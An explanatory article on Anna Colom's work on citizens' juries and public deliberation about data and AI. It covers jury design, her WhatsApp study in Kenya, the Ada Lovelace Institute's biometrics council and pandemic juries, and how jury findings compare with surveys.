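# Anna Colom on citizens' juries and public deliberation about data and AI

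## Who Anna Colom is and how a citizens' jury works

In public deliberation, people learn about an issue, hear different views, discuss them and reach reasoned conclusions together. Governments, councils and charities usually organise it around a mini-public, a group of ordinary people chosen to reflect the diversity of a population. A citizens' jury is a small mini-public that hears evidence on a set question and makes recommendations, but it has no legal power. Anna Colom, a political and social scientist, works on what such processes can add to decisions about data and artificial intelligence, and on who misses out on taking part.

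Colom took a degree in journalism in Barcelona and a master's in development studies at SOAS in London. According to mySociety's *Anna Colom*, a speaker profile from her time as a doctoral student, she had worked as a researcher for the London School of Economics and as a senior research manager at BBC Media Action, where she evaluated media projects across Africa. She completed her doctorate at the Open University in 2023. Partnership on AI's *Industry, Academic, and Civil Society Leaders Join PAI's Global Task Force* (2023) lists her as Public Participation and Research Lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute that studies how data and AI affect people and society. Her job there was to bring public perspectives into policy, research and decision-making, according to 4YFN's *Anna Colom*. By October 2024 she had moved to The Data Tank, a Brussels non-profit that promotes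 responsible data reuse (using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for), where she became Senior Policy Lead.

A recurring claim in this work is that the public can understand AI. In defn's *7df1b8716726 Anna Colom*, an episode of a podcast for programmers recorded that October, she discussed the common objection that AI is too complex to explain to the public. Drawing partly on an evidence review she had co-written at the institute, she argued that research on deliberative democracy has answered this objection: people have "quite nuanced views about the technology once they learned" about it and had a real chance to take part. She added that people want more than a survey or a consultation, and would like a part in the decision itself. This is a separate claim, because a jury can show that its members understood a hard subject without anyone in power taking notice.

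Others who have watched such groups agree with Colom that participants can understand the subject. In *Civic Participation in the Datafied Society*, Hintz, Dencik and colleagues (2022) looked at British mini-publics on data and AI and concluded that people without expertise can investigate highly technical topics and write detailed policy proposals. Connected by Data's *AI Funders Conference* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the People's Panel on AI, a group that met around a series of public AI events in late 2023. Connected by Data organised that panel and so had a stake in its success. The judgement of Hintz and colleagues carries more weight because they are sceptical about much else in these exercises.

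### How a jury runs

A jury begins with a commissioner, typically a public body or a charity that wants advice, and an organiser who runs the process. Together they choose the jury's question, and its wording matters a good deal. A jury asked "Should the police use facial recognition?" can say no, while a jury asked "What safeguards should apply when the police use facial recognition?" is expected to take its use as given. The question can also be broad or narrow. A 2019 jury in Manchester considered AI in criminal justice, recruitment and healthcare, which is a broad remit for one small group. Hintz and colleagues found that deliberations had the most direct influence when they kept to a narrow policy issue, but a narrow remit also lets the commissioner shape the agenda and steer how participants see the problem. They warn of participation washing, which means using public involvement to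 make a decision look legitimate without letting it affect the decision.

Next the organiser recruits the jurors by sortition, a lottery that usually works within quotas for traits such as age, sex, ethnicity and region. Most juries have about 12 to 30 people. Organisers normally pay jurors for their time, because otherwise the panel would fill with people who can afford to give up several days.

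During recruitment, the organiser also chooses the experts. Some explain, as neutrally as they can, what the technology does, how often it fails and what the law already allows. Others argue a position, and the organiser looks for speakers on each side. A careful organiser also sets up an advisory group of people who disagree with one another to check the speaker list and briefing material for slant. The experts usually get strict instructions to keep their talks short, avoid jargon and leave plenty of time for questions.

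The jury spends its first sessions learning. Members hear the talks, question the speakers and, in many juries, ask for evidence the organiser had not planned to provide. On the People's Panel, members worked out their own questions with help from facilitators. HVM, the company that facilitated the panel, says in *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) that this support enabled members to take part in the AI events "meaningfully and with confidence".

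Then the jurors discuss what they have heard, mostly in small groups. Each table has a facilitator, who has no say in the outcome. The facilitator's job is to bring in quiet members, stop confident ones from taking over, and raise arguments the table has skipped. Jurors don't have to agree, but they should be able to give reasons that someone who disagrees with them would recognise as reasons.

Towards the end, jurors draft recommendations in their own words. Groups exchange drafts, raise objections, and merge or cut recommendations. Many juries finish by voting on each recommendation, so readers can tell whether support was nearly unanimous or a narrow majority. Some also publish the dissenters' reasons.

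Finally, the commissioner responds. Good practice is to reply publicly to each recommendation, either accepting it or giving reasons for rejecting it, but the format does not require this. As Hintz and colleagues put it, these initiatives may open up a policy debate, but they do not transfer decision-making power to citizens.

### Filling fifty seats

Suppose a city wants a panel of 50, which is large for a jury but makes the arithmetic easy because each seat represents two per cent of the population. The organiser converts the census shares, which are invented for this example, into seats.

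| Trait | Share of residents | Exact seats | Seats on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 26 | 26 |
| Men | 48% | 24 | 24 |
| Aged 16–29 | 22% | 11 | 11 |
| Aged 30–44 | 26% | 13 | 13 |
| Aged 45–64 | 32% | 16 | 16 |
| Aged 65 and over | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| White | 81% | 40.5 | 40 |
| Asian | 9% | 4.5 | 4 |
| Black | 7% | 3.5 | 4 |
| Mixed or other | 3% | 1.5 | 2 |

Dividing the seats by ethnicity produces half-seats. Rounding them all down leaves two seats unfilled, which the organiser in this example gives to the two smallest groups. Another organiser might allocate them differently.

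The organiser now posts invitations to, say, 10,000 random addresses, and 400 people volunteer. Volunteers are not a representative sample. If 160 of them are 65 or over, a plain lottery would give that age group about 20 of the 50 seats, twice its share of the population. With the quota, those 160 compete for 10 seats, while the 44 volunteers under 30 compete for 11. On age alone, an older volunteer has a 1 in 16 chance of being selected and a younger one has a 1 in 4 chance. The organiser accepts these unequal odds to get a panel that resembles the city.

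Each person counts towards one quota for every trait. A 70-year-old Black woman takes one of the 26 seats for women, one of the 10 for the oldest group and one of the 4 for Black residents, so organisers generally use software to find a combination of 50 people that meets every quota. Because the table sets each trait separately, the four Black panellists could all be young men without breaking any quota. The quotas also don't correct for interest in the subject, since all 400 candidates chose to answer a letter about it. Some organisers add a quota for education, or for people's attitudes to the topic, to reduce this bias.

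Proportionality may also be the wrong aim, because data systems do not harm everyone equally. Hintz and colleagues report calls to prioritize the communities they harm. For example, a panel on facial recognition might reserve eight seats for Black residents instead of four. The panel would hear more from people the technology is more likely to misidentify, but it would no longer mirror the city's population.

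### Assemblies, focus groups and consultations

A citizens' assembly works much like a citizens' jury but is larger, and it usually meets for longer and considers a broader question. The Civil Service blog's *Empowering people* (2024) describes one in the London borough of Waltham Forest, where about 50 residents spent five days over three weekends discussing the future of neighbourhood policing. The two formats overlap, and organisers do not always use the names consistently.

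In a focus group, by contrast, a researcher brings together perhaps six to twelve people, often for an hour or two, to find out how they think and talk about something. The participants need not learn anything beforehand or agree on anything afterwards, and the researcher writes up the conclusions, whereas jurors write their own.

In a public consultation, an authority publishes a proposal and invites anyone to comment. Campaigners and companies with money at stake are more likely to reply than a night-shift worker with no strong view, and the people who reply never have to hear one another. Colom is even more critical of governments that collect social media posts and then say they know what the public wants. She told defn that this is "just the opposite of public participation".

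### A discussion on WhatsApp in western Kenya

Colom's own experiment falls between a focus group and a deliberation. It was part of her doctoral research in Busia, a largely rural Kenyan county on the Ugandan border, where she spent eight months in 2018 and 2019 with young activists connected to a civil society organisation called Siasa Place. She reported it in *Using WhatsApp for focus group discussions* (2022), in the journal *Qualitative Research*. Her thesis, *Citizenship Capabilities and Instant Messaging in Western Kenya* (2023), which carries her full surname, Colom Miras, also describes the method. It explains that she did not want to take up the activists' scarce time together at training days, so she held the discussion on WhatsApp, where they already did much of their organising.

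Five women and five men took part in a group created for this. They agreed on a starting time, and Colom posted questions through the day, numbered and in bold so that anyone returning from work could find the thread. Live discussion of the last topic ended at about five in the afternoon, and the group stayed open for late comments until 24 hours had passed. She offered small payments for airtime. She then checked the transcript against a published definition of deliberation, which requires a group to weigh the pros and cons of options, state its core values and make choices respectfully and on equal terms.

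She concluded that WhatsApp can support this kind of deliberation. Participants exchanged differing views, found common ground and agreed on possible ways forward. The setting also seemed to help people speak. Women spoke up more readily than at some of the face-to-face meetings she had attended, and one participant said that in open meetings, by contrast, older people tend to water down what young people contribute.

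The study covered one group of ten activists, all with access to WhatsApp. Colom both moderated the discussion and assessed it, and her remark about the women is an impression, not based on a count of messages. The group was also not a mini-public, because its members were not chosen by lottery, heard no expert evidence and had no authority waiting for their answer. The article shows that deliberation over a messaging app is possible, but not how often it would happen. Dedios-Sanguineti, Guarin and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Meaningful Interaction in Focus Group Discussions Conducted Over WhatsApp*, have since addressed a related gap, the lack of systematic tools for judging how people in a focus group respond to one another. Their scale separates bare statements of a stance from basic and complex interaction, and they found that complex interaction can emerge on WhatsApp too.

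The three WhatsApp groups that the activists ran themselves, which Colom also observed, are perhaps a more useful comparison. Members sometimes deliberated there, but usually briefly and about practical matters such as a venue or a date. Many of the messages were job adverts, grant notices and photographs, and after seven months two members of one group complained that discussion and leadership had dried up. Discussion on the same app had been much fuller when someone set questions and moderated. Colom noted in her fieldwork diary that leadership, facilitation or structure might explain the difference, which is also the reasoning behind putting a facilitator at every jury table.

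### Who could not take part

The thesis shows how limited internet access weakens the method, which the article could not show with its ten participants. In the 2019 census, 45.3 per cent of men in Kenya's towns and cities had used the internet in the previous three months, compared with 11.3 per cent of women in rural areas. One activist told Colom that only six of a group's 23 members could use WhatsApp. Many people who counted as connected were online only occasionally, when they had bought a small data bundle or walked to somewhere with a signal, and discussions had often moved on by the time they saw them. Being able to join in whenever it suited them, the method's main attraction, was therefore much less useful to them.

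Meeting in person also excluded some people. Colom Miras found that some young people could not attend civic education sessions without payment, and that some young women could not attend even with it, because they had children to look after or other work to do. Facilitators sometimes used English, which shut out those who spoke it less well. *How can civic engagement better support young people*, her summary for Siasa Place's readers, adds that some participants faced control and even violence from their husbands if they spent too long outside the house.

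She calls her approach intersectional, meaning that she looks at how disadvantages combine. A young mother in a village with no signal has fewer ways round each obstacle than a young woman in town who has a signal and no children, although a quota for age and sex would treat them as interchangeable. Sortition might well pick the young mother, but for her to attend and speak, an organiser would have to arrange childcare, transport and a facilitator who shares her language. Siasa Place gave its activists allowances for data and their connections were still intermittent, so money alone may not be enough.

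## What participants concluded in the Ada Lovelace Institute's deliberations

Between 2020 and 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, where Colom was working by 2023, asked groups of up to 50 people how companies and public bodies should be allowed to use face scans, voice recordings and health records. The Citizens' Biometrics Council considered biometrics, technologies that identify or classify people by bodily traits such as the face or voice. Thirty of its members met again in November 2022 to question the UK's data protection regulator. Two citizens' juries in July 2021 examined the data systems that the UK had used or planned during the COVID-19 pandemic.

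Aidan Peppin wrote the institute's report on the Council, with contributions from Reema Patel and Imogen Parker, and was lead author of the report on the 2022 meetings. Neither report credits Colom, and it is unclear whether she had any part in the pandemic juries. Her documented connection is that she used the results in an evidence review she co-wrote at the institute. *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023) drew on nine deliberative processes as well as surveys and interviews. It quotes a Council member who was happy to use biometrics at the bank but uneasy about the police using them in the street, and it includes the pandemic jurors' warning against a "two-tiered society".

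### The Citizens' Biometrics Council

The institute had called for a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019, and it set up the Citizens' Biometrics Council to learn what informed members of the public would accept. Peppin (2021) explains in *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* that a market research agency recruited two groups of 30, one from around Bristol and one from around Manchester. The agency looked for people who differed in age, ethnicity, disability, social background and attitudes to data, rather than holding a lottery. Some people withdrew because of the pandemic and the organisers found replacements. In the end, 50 people attended most of the workshops.

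The workshops ran from February to October 2020 and took 60 hours. Lockdown interrupted the weekend meetings, so both groups finished on Zoom in sessions of up to two hours. Members questioned 14 speakers, including a Metropolitan Police officer, staff of companies that sell biometric systems, and a campaigner from the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch.

The institute also convened three smaller groups, one each for people from ethnic minorities, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people. Each group had seven to twelve members, who met before the Council began, to suggest topics for it, and again afterwards, to comment on its findings. At least one person from each group joined the Council itself. This approach can give more say to the people a technology is most likely to harm without filling the main panel with them, but it worked only partly here. LGBTQI+ participants said the Council talked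 more about racism than about prejudice against gay and transgender people.

At the end, members worked in small groups to write 30 recommendations on what is or isn't OK in the use of biometrics. The Council as a whole did not have to agree on them. Peppin warns against reading them as a consensus, and a reader cannot tell whether five members or 45 supported any one of them.

Nine recommendations concerned law and oversight. Members had heard that several regulators each covered part of the field, leaving overlaps and gaps. They asked for a single independent body that could license uses of biometrics in advance and punish misuse, citing the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, as a model. In one recommendation, they proposed a Biometrics Act with prison among its penalties. In another, they asked that the penalty for a breach be greater than the profit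 from selling the data. In several, they called for the public to take part in oversight, for example on an ethics committee that would assess every use and publish its findings. They also asked, in one recommendation, for a halt to large-scale use until new laws were in place.

Members differed on how accurate the technology must be. One recommendation set a minimum of 99 per cent for the police and 95 per cent for everyone else, while another required 100 per cent. Such figures are hard to apply because a system can fail by missing a wanted person or by flagging an innocent one. For example, a police camera that wrongly flagged one in every hundred innocent passers-by would be correct for 99 per cent of them, but in a crowd of 20,000 it would flag about 200 people by mistake.

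The members' discussions help explain these numbers. Members had learned that many facial recognition systems make more mistakes with Black and Asian faces. A young Black man asked whether the technology would carry over the stigma that already got people like him stopped for no reason. Some speakers then asked what would happen if the systems were perfectly accurate, which would make them better tools for surveillance. Most members thought such systems would still need safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly argued in its 2022 policy report *Countermeasures* that police could use even a technically sound system to over-police marginalised communities.

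Council members had mixed views on policing. Some put the safety of the group above individual rights. Others worried about who might end up on a police watchlist, and one asked whether going to a climate protest would be enough to put someone on it. One member wondered whether facial recognition might make stop and search fairer, since officers have biases too. Another thought that adding technology to a power the police had abused would not improve young Black men's trust in the police. In one recommendation, members accepted cameras watching crowds outside a railway station but rejected biometrics on officers' body-worn cameras, which they expected to affect Black people and other ethnic minorities most.

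Members also wanted consent rules to vary by setting. They thought a gym or shop should ask people to opt in, and should serve them equally well if they refuse. They recognised that opt-in consent would not work for policing, because the people the police were looking for would all opt out. For public health and safety, some thought broad public approval could replace individual consent, as long as there were checks on how the authorities used the data.

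### Questioning the regulator

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, considered these recommendations when it began drafting guidance for organisations that use biometrics. It then asked the institute to help bring the Council back. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023) reports that 32 of the original members volunteered within two days. The organisers chose 30 with varied backgrounds and paid each £130. The group met online on three evenings in November 2022, for a little over five hours in all, with reading and tasks in between.

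Most members welcomed the ICO's plans, particularly on fairness, consent and transparency, but were less sure that the ICO could enforce them. Several said that a company worth billions might treat a fine of a few million pounds as a cost of doing business. Others pointed out that the ICO could not know about every firm using biometrics, and that it seemed to act mostly after the harm was done. When asked whether binding rules or advisory guidance mattered more, 25 of 29 chose binding rules. They split more evenly on whether governance should deal with present uses or prepare for future ones, with 17 choosing future uses and 12 choosing present ones, according to *Listening to the public*.

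The participants' doubts about guidance have some support. Hintz and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab found that British oversight bodies tend to rely on guidance and ethical frameworks because they lack enforcement powers.

Members returned to the issue of consent with examples from their own lives. A bank answered customers faster if they accepted voice recognition, and a cruise line had offered one passenger no alternative to a face scan. A member whose fingers aren't straight asked what would happen to people whose hands a scanner cannot read. Many members still wanted new legislation, although they understood that the ICO could not pass it.

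These 30 people had already spent 60 hours on the project, and anyone who had lost faith in it had less reason to return. Their warm reception of the ICO may therefore overstate how favourably other informed people would react. Their criticism is harder to dismiss because they were inclined to like the exercise.

### The pandemic juries

In July 2021 the institute ran two online juries with the University of Edinburgh and the Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law, a legal research institute. Each jury had 25 members and deliberated for 10 hours, according to the Bingham Centre's *Weekly Update*. The organisers recruited a mix of people from across the UK, including extra people at high clinical risk from COVID-19.

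The jurors had to say what good governance of data-driven technologies looks like and which uses of those technologies are proportionate in a pandemic. They worked from real cases: vaccine passports, algorithms that scored people's clinical risk, and a plan to collect patient records from family doctors for research and planning.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *The rule of trust* (2022) condenses the participants' discussions into seven principles, including accountability, protection of personal freedoms and time limits on emergency measures. It also reports three red lines. Technologies must not create a two-tiered society, emergency measures must end when the pandemic ends, and nobody should use technology to surveil, influence, profile or predict the behaviour of individuals. Taken literally, the third would rule out some forms of contact tracing.

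Much of the jurors' reasoning was about the government's conduct. They brought up the lockdown journey of Dominic Cummings, then a senior adviser to the prime minister, and said people saw less reason to follow rules that officials ignored. They also objected that apps moved work from the state to individuals, who now had to download them, respond to alerts and prove their COVID status at the door. Some thought individuals should bear part of the responsibility but wanted legal checks on the government's share. Jurors saw the value of patient records to medical research but wanted to know who would use the data and for what. Some said information was not enough unless people also had a choice.

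Like the Council, they recommended an independent body that includes members of the public alongside policymakers and experts. The two groups had different members and discussed different subjects, so their agreement is less likely to be a quirk of one panel. However, the institute organised both, so they are not fully independent tests.

### What became of the call for an independent body

The Council proposed a single biometrics regulator, but the institute immediately softened the proposal. In its 2021 report, the institute said that a new body might add to the confusion, and suggested giving more power to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, a post the government was already creating.

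The Ada Lovelace Institute had commissioned a separate legal review from the barrister Matthew Ryder, published in June 2022. Ryder recommended new primary legislation and a regulator that would publish a register of biometric systems in the public sector, as Biometric Update's *Ryder review calls for biometrics regulation through new comprehensive legislation* reports.

In December 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, opened a consultation on a new legal framework. Its *Options assessment* called existing oversight a "patchwork" that was hard to understand, which was also the Council's complaint. William Page objected in *Two cameras, two rules* that the reforms focused only on law enforcement, and argued that police and private users should meet consistent standards. The ICO replied in the *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation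 on a new legal framework* (2026) that data protection law must stay central to any new system.

The government announced its decision on 4 November 2026. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it promised an independent watchdog and a specific law on police use of facial recognition. The plan meets some of the Council's demands but not others.

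| Council recommendations, 2020 | Government announcement, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| One independent body in place of many | A new body that takes over and expands existing oversight roles |
| Law covering public and private users | A framework for police and other public bodies, with a separate legal code for businesses |
| Licences before use | A code of practice for police, with no licensing scheme announced |
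| Fines, and possibly prison | Court injunctions, in extreme cases, against forces that break the rules |
| Removal of racial bias before use | Independent testing for bias by age, gender and race |
| Members of the public involved in oversight | No public seats announced |

None of this is law yet. The government had not put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament by 17 November, when William Webster, the current commissioner, published his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He welcomed the single body but asked whether it would have enough money and how anyone would enforce the code for businesses. The police framework covers only England and Wales, not Scotland or Northern Ireland, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition*.

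There is little evidence that the Council led to the new watchdog. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) lists what the government considered besides the consultation responses, and the Council is not included: a survey of 3,920 adults, discussions with civil society groups, police and regulators, and a public dialogue with under-represented groups. Others had also made the same case before the Council reported in March 2021. The ICO and two former commissioners had said that the law was out of date, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal found "fundamental deficiencies" in the rules on police facial recognition. The Council may have strengthened an argument that lawyers and regulators were already making.

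Its influence on the ICO is better documented. The regulator sent staff to the 2022 workshops and said that members' views "helped us in framing what the law expects organisations to do". In that statement, it did not identify any passage it had rewritten as a result.

The Ada Lovelace Institute says on *Public Participation & Research*, a page about its own work, that evidence from the Council informed and influenced the UK's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill and the EU's AI Act. The page includes no clause, amendment or official statement to support this, and the UK bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election.

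### How experts shape a jury's conclusions

If a jury's conclusions are to influence policy, it matters how far they are the jurors' own. In *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, Helen Kennedy, Robin Steedman and Rhianne Jones (2022) traced how an expert influenced a jury they ran in the summer of 2019. Twelve people spent a day drawing up criteria for trustworthy data systems. Kennedy and Jones gave the expert talks, and Steedman facilitated.

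Before hearing from any expert, the jurors wrote a first list of criteria, which included transparency, personal control and an easy way to opt out. Kennedy then presented five benefits and five risks of data-driven systems. The last risk was "technological dependency", the habit of deferring to a system because it looks objective. Most of the question session was about that risk, and afterwards the jurors added six criteria, four of them directly related to it.

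None of the six reached the top five when jurors ranked their criteria before lunch. But by the end of the day, the jurors had agreed to rank the need for "human fail-safes" fifth. Kennedy and colleagues had not seen this preference in earlier research on public attitudes, and they attribute it to Kennedy's choice of risks.

The size of the effect is uncertain because this was one small jury and no second jury heard a different talk. A change of mind is not always a fault, since people join a jury to learn, and Kennedy had told them about a recognised problem. The worry is that the jurors might have finished with a different list if she had ended on a different risk.

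What the pandemic jurors were shown may also have influenced their conclusions. Claudia Pagliari of the University of Edinburgh showed them a "wheel of good governance" with eight headings, and the institute combined her concepts with the jurors' own themes to produce its seven principles. Transparency, accountability and equity appear in both the wheel and the principles. Jurors gave their own reasons for all three, but nobody can know whether they would have chosen them unprompted. Time limits and emergency planning are not on the wheel, so they more likely came from the jurors.

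The Council had better protection. It heard 14 speakers with opposing interests over several months, so no single talk could dominate as Kennedy's did. An oversight group also advised on the evidence, but three of its seven named members were speakers themselves, from the police, the ICO and the identity company Yoti, while Big Brother Watch had no seat.

Peppin reports no notable differences between the topics raised in Bristol and Manchester, but both groups followed the same programme, so any slant in it would have affected both. Giving parallel juries different speakers would be a stronger test of the programme's influence. Organisers can also keep the jurors' lists from before and after each talk, as Kennedy and colleagues did, which lets readers see an expert's influence but doesn't prevent it.

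Facilitators have influence too. Steedman often turned jurors' long remarks into the short criteria that went on the list. The Council's report reduces this problem by printing the recommendations in members' own words, apart from minor edits, and keeping the institute's interpretation separate. Kennedy and colleagues doubt that any design can remove such effects and ask researchers to be open about their own role.

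### How commissioners shape the agenda

Hintz and colleagues warn that a commissioner can narrow the agenda. Of the three processes, this warning applies least to the Council. According to *Listening to the public*, members devised their own question, and asking "What is or isn't OK?" left them free to reject a technology outright. But the institute still chose the subject, the speakers and most of the evidence, and it had already publicly supported a moratorium.

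The 2022 meetings were much narrower. The ICO supplied the proposals and helped to write the research questions. Its staff and the institute's gave all the presentations, so members heard no outside critic. However, the ICO was about to publish guidance and could use members' comments, which fits Hintz and colleagues' finding that a narrow focus brings more direct influence. The organisers also asked members about matters outside the ICO's powers, which allowed them to put their demand for legislation on record, although the ICO could not grant it.

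The second question put to the pandemic juries assumed that some uses of data-driven technology are proportionate. The jurors' red lines show that they could push back, but the question a jury is asked can still change the impression it leaves. The University of Manchester's *More transparency key to public support for health data sharing* describes other juries, which spent 36 hours considering three specific data-sharing schemes from the pandemic. Between 87 and 100 per cent of those jurors at least broadly supported each scheme, which sounds far more favourable than *The rule of trust*. The question may not explain the whole difference, because the schemes, speakers and time allowed also differed. Both sets of jurors wanted more transparency.

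The institute's jurors discussed vaccine passports in July 2021, while ministers were signalling support for them, but the institute didn't publish the jurors' conclusions until a year later.

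## How jury findings compare with surveys and interviews

The Ada Lovelace Institute's panels had at most 50 members each, so their conclusions would be more convincing if researchers using other methods had reached them too. Colom, Field Reid and Modhvadia made that comparison in an evidence review, which the institute published in October 2023, days before the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety.

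Field Reid and colleagues searched online by keyword, added the institute's own research, and considered studies they received through professional contacts. They kept the work whose methods they trusted and grouped its findings by theme. The evidence dates back to 2014, but most of it is from 2018 or later. It includes 14 representative surveys, nine deliberative processes, six interview or focus-group studies and one peer-research study, in which people with experience of the problem help carry out the research.

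This was a rapid review. A systematic review would normally include its search terms and a list of rejected studies, so that another team could repeat the work. Field Reid and colleagues say that theirs is not comprehensive, and their account of the method does not spell out how they judged quality, so readers have to trust their judgement.

### What each method can show

A representative survey can show how common a view is, how it differs between groups and whether it is changing. It is much worse at showing why people hold it. Respondents mostly choose from prewritten answers, and they may never have thought about the subject. In the institute's 2023 survey, only 19 per cent had heard of AI that assesses claims for welfare benefits, so most people who gave an opinion on it were reacting to a short description they had just read.

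Interviews and focus groups can show why people hold the views they report in surveys. For example, 64 per cent of respondents to the same survey worried that employers would rely too heavily on AI when recruiting. Field Reid and colleagues discuss this figure alongside workshops in which an American participant objected to an algorithm overriding everything a person had worked for, and a Finnish participant doubted that AI could know who was suited to a job. Researchers can't tell from a few dozen conversations how many people share such reasons.

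Deliberation can show what people would recommend after learning about a subject. In co-designed research, such as the peer study, participants also help define the problem and decide how to investigate it.

The review also compares how much power each method gives participants. It uses a scale from the International Association for Public Participation, a professional body, with levels that rise from "consult" to "involve", "collaborate" and "empower". Field Reid and colleagues class surveys, interviews and focus groups as consultation. They place juries and co-designed research anywhere from "involve" to "empower", depending on whether the results affect a decision. A jury that doesn't affect a decision may therefore give its members little more power than a survey would.

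### Where the methods agree

Juries and surveys agree most clearly on regulation. The review relies heavily on the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), a survey of 4,010 adults in Britain in late 2022. Asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 62 per cent chose laws and regulations and 59 per cent chose a procedure for appealing to a human. For keeping AI safe, 41 per cent chose an independent regulator, more than any other option. The biometrics council and pandemic juries had also asked for independent oversight, as had people in a public dialogue on health data for the NHS AI Lab, part of England's health service.

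People also distrusted private companies whichever method researchers used. In the survey, 66 per cent were concerned about private firms developing AI to assess welfare claims, compared with 42 per cent for universities. Many people interviewed about healthcare technology expected companies to serve only their own interests.

Respondents liked some uses of AI but still worried about them. In the survey, 88 per cent thought AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan was beneficial, but 56 per cent feared that professionals would rely on it too much. Participants in the NHS dialogue similarly saw gains in speed and precision but wanted independent oversight of decisions.

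### Explainability against accuracy

The methods seem to conflict on whether an AI system should explain its decisions if doing so makes them less accurate. Field Reid and colleagues report that people generally want the explanation, but that this depends on context. Their bibliography includes a 2022 paper by Anne-Marie Nussberger and others, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in artificial intelligence*, so the evidence available to them was already divided.

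The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute asked their respondents about AI decisions in general. Only 10 per cent said accuracy mattered more than an explanation. Another 26 per cent wanted an explanation in some circumstances, even if that made the decisions less accurate, and 22 per cent always wanted one. The largest group, 31 per cent, said that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them.

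Two citizens' juries considered the same trade-off in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. According to van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, each had 18 members and lasted five days. Most jurors answered an advert on a job website, and the organisers used quotas to match them to the population of England. After hearing witnesses, the jurors chose between three automated systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but gave a full explanation of its decisions. System B was as accurate as the expert and showed which factors mattered, though not how. System C was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

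The jurors voted on four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching donor kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants, and a criminal justice case that depended on the risk of reoffending.

| Use | System A: full explanation | System B: partial explanation | System C: most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

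In healthcare, most jurors thought a correct decision mattered far more than an explanation of it. One compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Rejected job applicants, by contrast, could use an explanation to do better next time, and jurors doubted there was one best person for a job. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data, and some doubted that a machine could judge anyone's potential to reoffend.

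The survey report's introduction wrongly cites the study by van der Veer and colleagues as showing that juries put explainability ahead of accuracy, but jurors in both healthcare cases prioritised accuracy.

Part of the conflict comes from the survey's wording. A juror who chose System C for strokes and System A for offenders would probably have ticked "in some circumstances", and so would not be among the 10 per cent who put accuracy first. The survey also let people reject computer decisions altogether, whereas all three of the jurors' systems were automated. If respondents who insisted on human decisions or gave no preference are excluded, the share who put accuracy first rises from 10 to 17 per cent.

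Even combined, the respondents who put accuracy first and those who wanted explanations only in some circumstances made up 36 per cent of the survey. No other survey answer fits choosing an unexplained system for a stroke patient, yet 86 per cent of jurors chose such a system.

The concrete setting probably accounts for much of the difference, since people give up an explanation more easily when the alternative is a missed stroke. What the jurors learned may also matter. They started out about as wary as the public, since 64 per cent of them were uncomfortable with fully automated decisions before the juries began, the same share as in a national survey that the organisers used as a benchmark. But van der Veer and colleagues report no vote on the four cases from before the evidence, so nobody can separate the effect of learning from the effect of the examples.

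The choice of witnesses may have widened the difference between healthcare and the other uses. Jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supported stroke survivors, but for recruitment and criminal justice they heard from the people who would operate the systems, not from rejected applicants or suspects. The organisers also set the accuracy levels to make the choices clear, though a simple, explainable model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one.

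Even so, the juries give a regulator a reason to treat some uses of AI differently from others, which the survey question could not. Van der Veer and colleagues advise against a blanket right to explanations and suggest separate rules for each field. The ICO, which helped pay for the juries, drew on them in guidance advising organisations to consider the context.

### Why a jury vote is not a poll

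It would be a mistake to report the stroke vote as "86 per cent of the public prefer accuracy". For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share giving a particular answer. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, so that *p* is 0.5. For 50 people:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 1.96 × 0.071 = 0.139, or about 14 percentage points.

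If 30 members of a 50-person panel, or 60 per cent, vote to ban a technology, support in the whole population could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent, so the vote does not establish that a majority wants the ban. That is a margin of error of 14 points either way. The equivalent margin is 16 points for the 36 jurors and about 1.5 points for a survey of 4,010 people, although weighting the survey answers makes its true margin somewhat larger. The stroke vote was so lopsided that a different draw of jurors would be unlikely to reverse it, but a different draw could more easily have reversed the recruitment vote, in which System B received 20 votes.

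The formula also overstates a real jury's precision, because jurors are volunteers and influence one another. In the recruitment votes, Manchester's 18 jurors split equally between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose System B, even though both groups had the same facilitators and heard the same presentations. The groups may have differed from the start, or a persuasive argument at one table may have spread through the room. Either way, we learn less about the country from 36 votes in two rooms than we would from 36 separate interviews with randomly chosen people.

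Jurors have spent days on a subject that most people have barely considered, so even a perfectly representative jury of thousands would estimate what the public might think after the same programme, rather than what it thinks now, as a poll does. That estimate can be more useful to a policymaker than current opinion, particularly on a technology few people have heard of. But a government that follows a jury may find that voters, who heard none of the evidence, disagree.

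In the 2023 survey, people with degrees and people who felt well informed about technology were less likely than others to think that the benefits of facial recognition outweighed their concerns. But people who already knew about AI for assessing cancer risk viewed it more favourably. A jury's informed view could therefore be more or less favourable than a poll result, depending on the technology.

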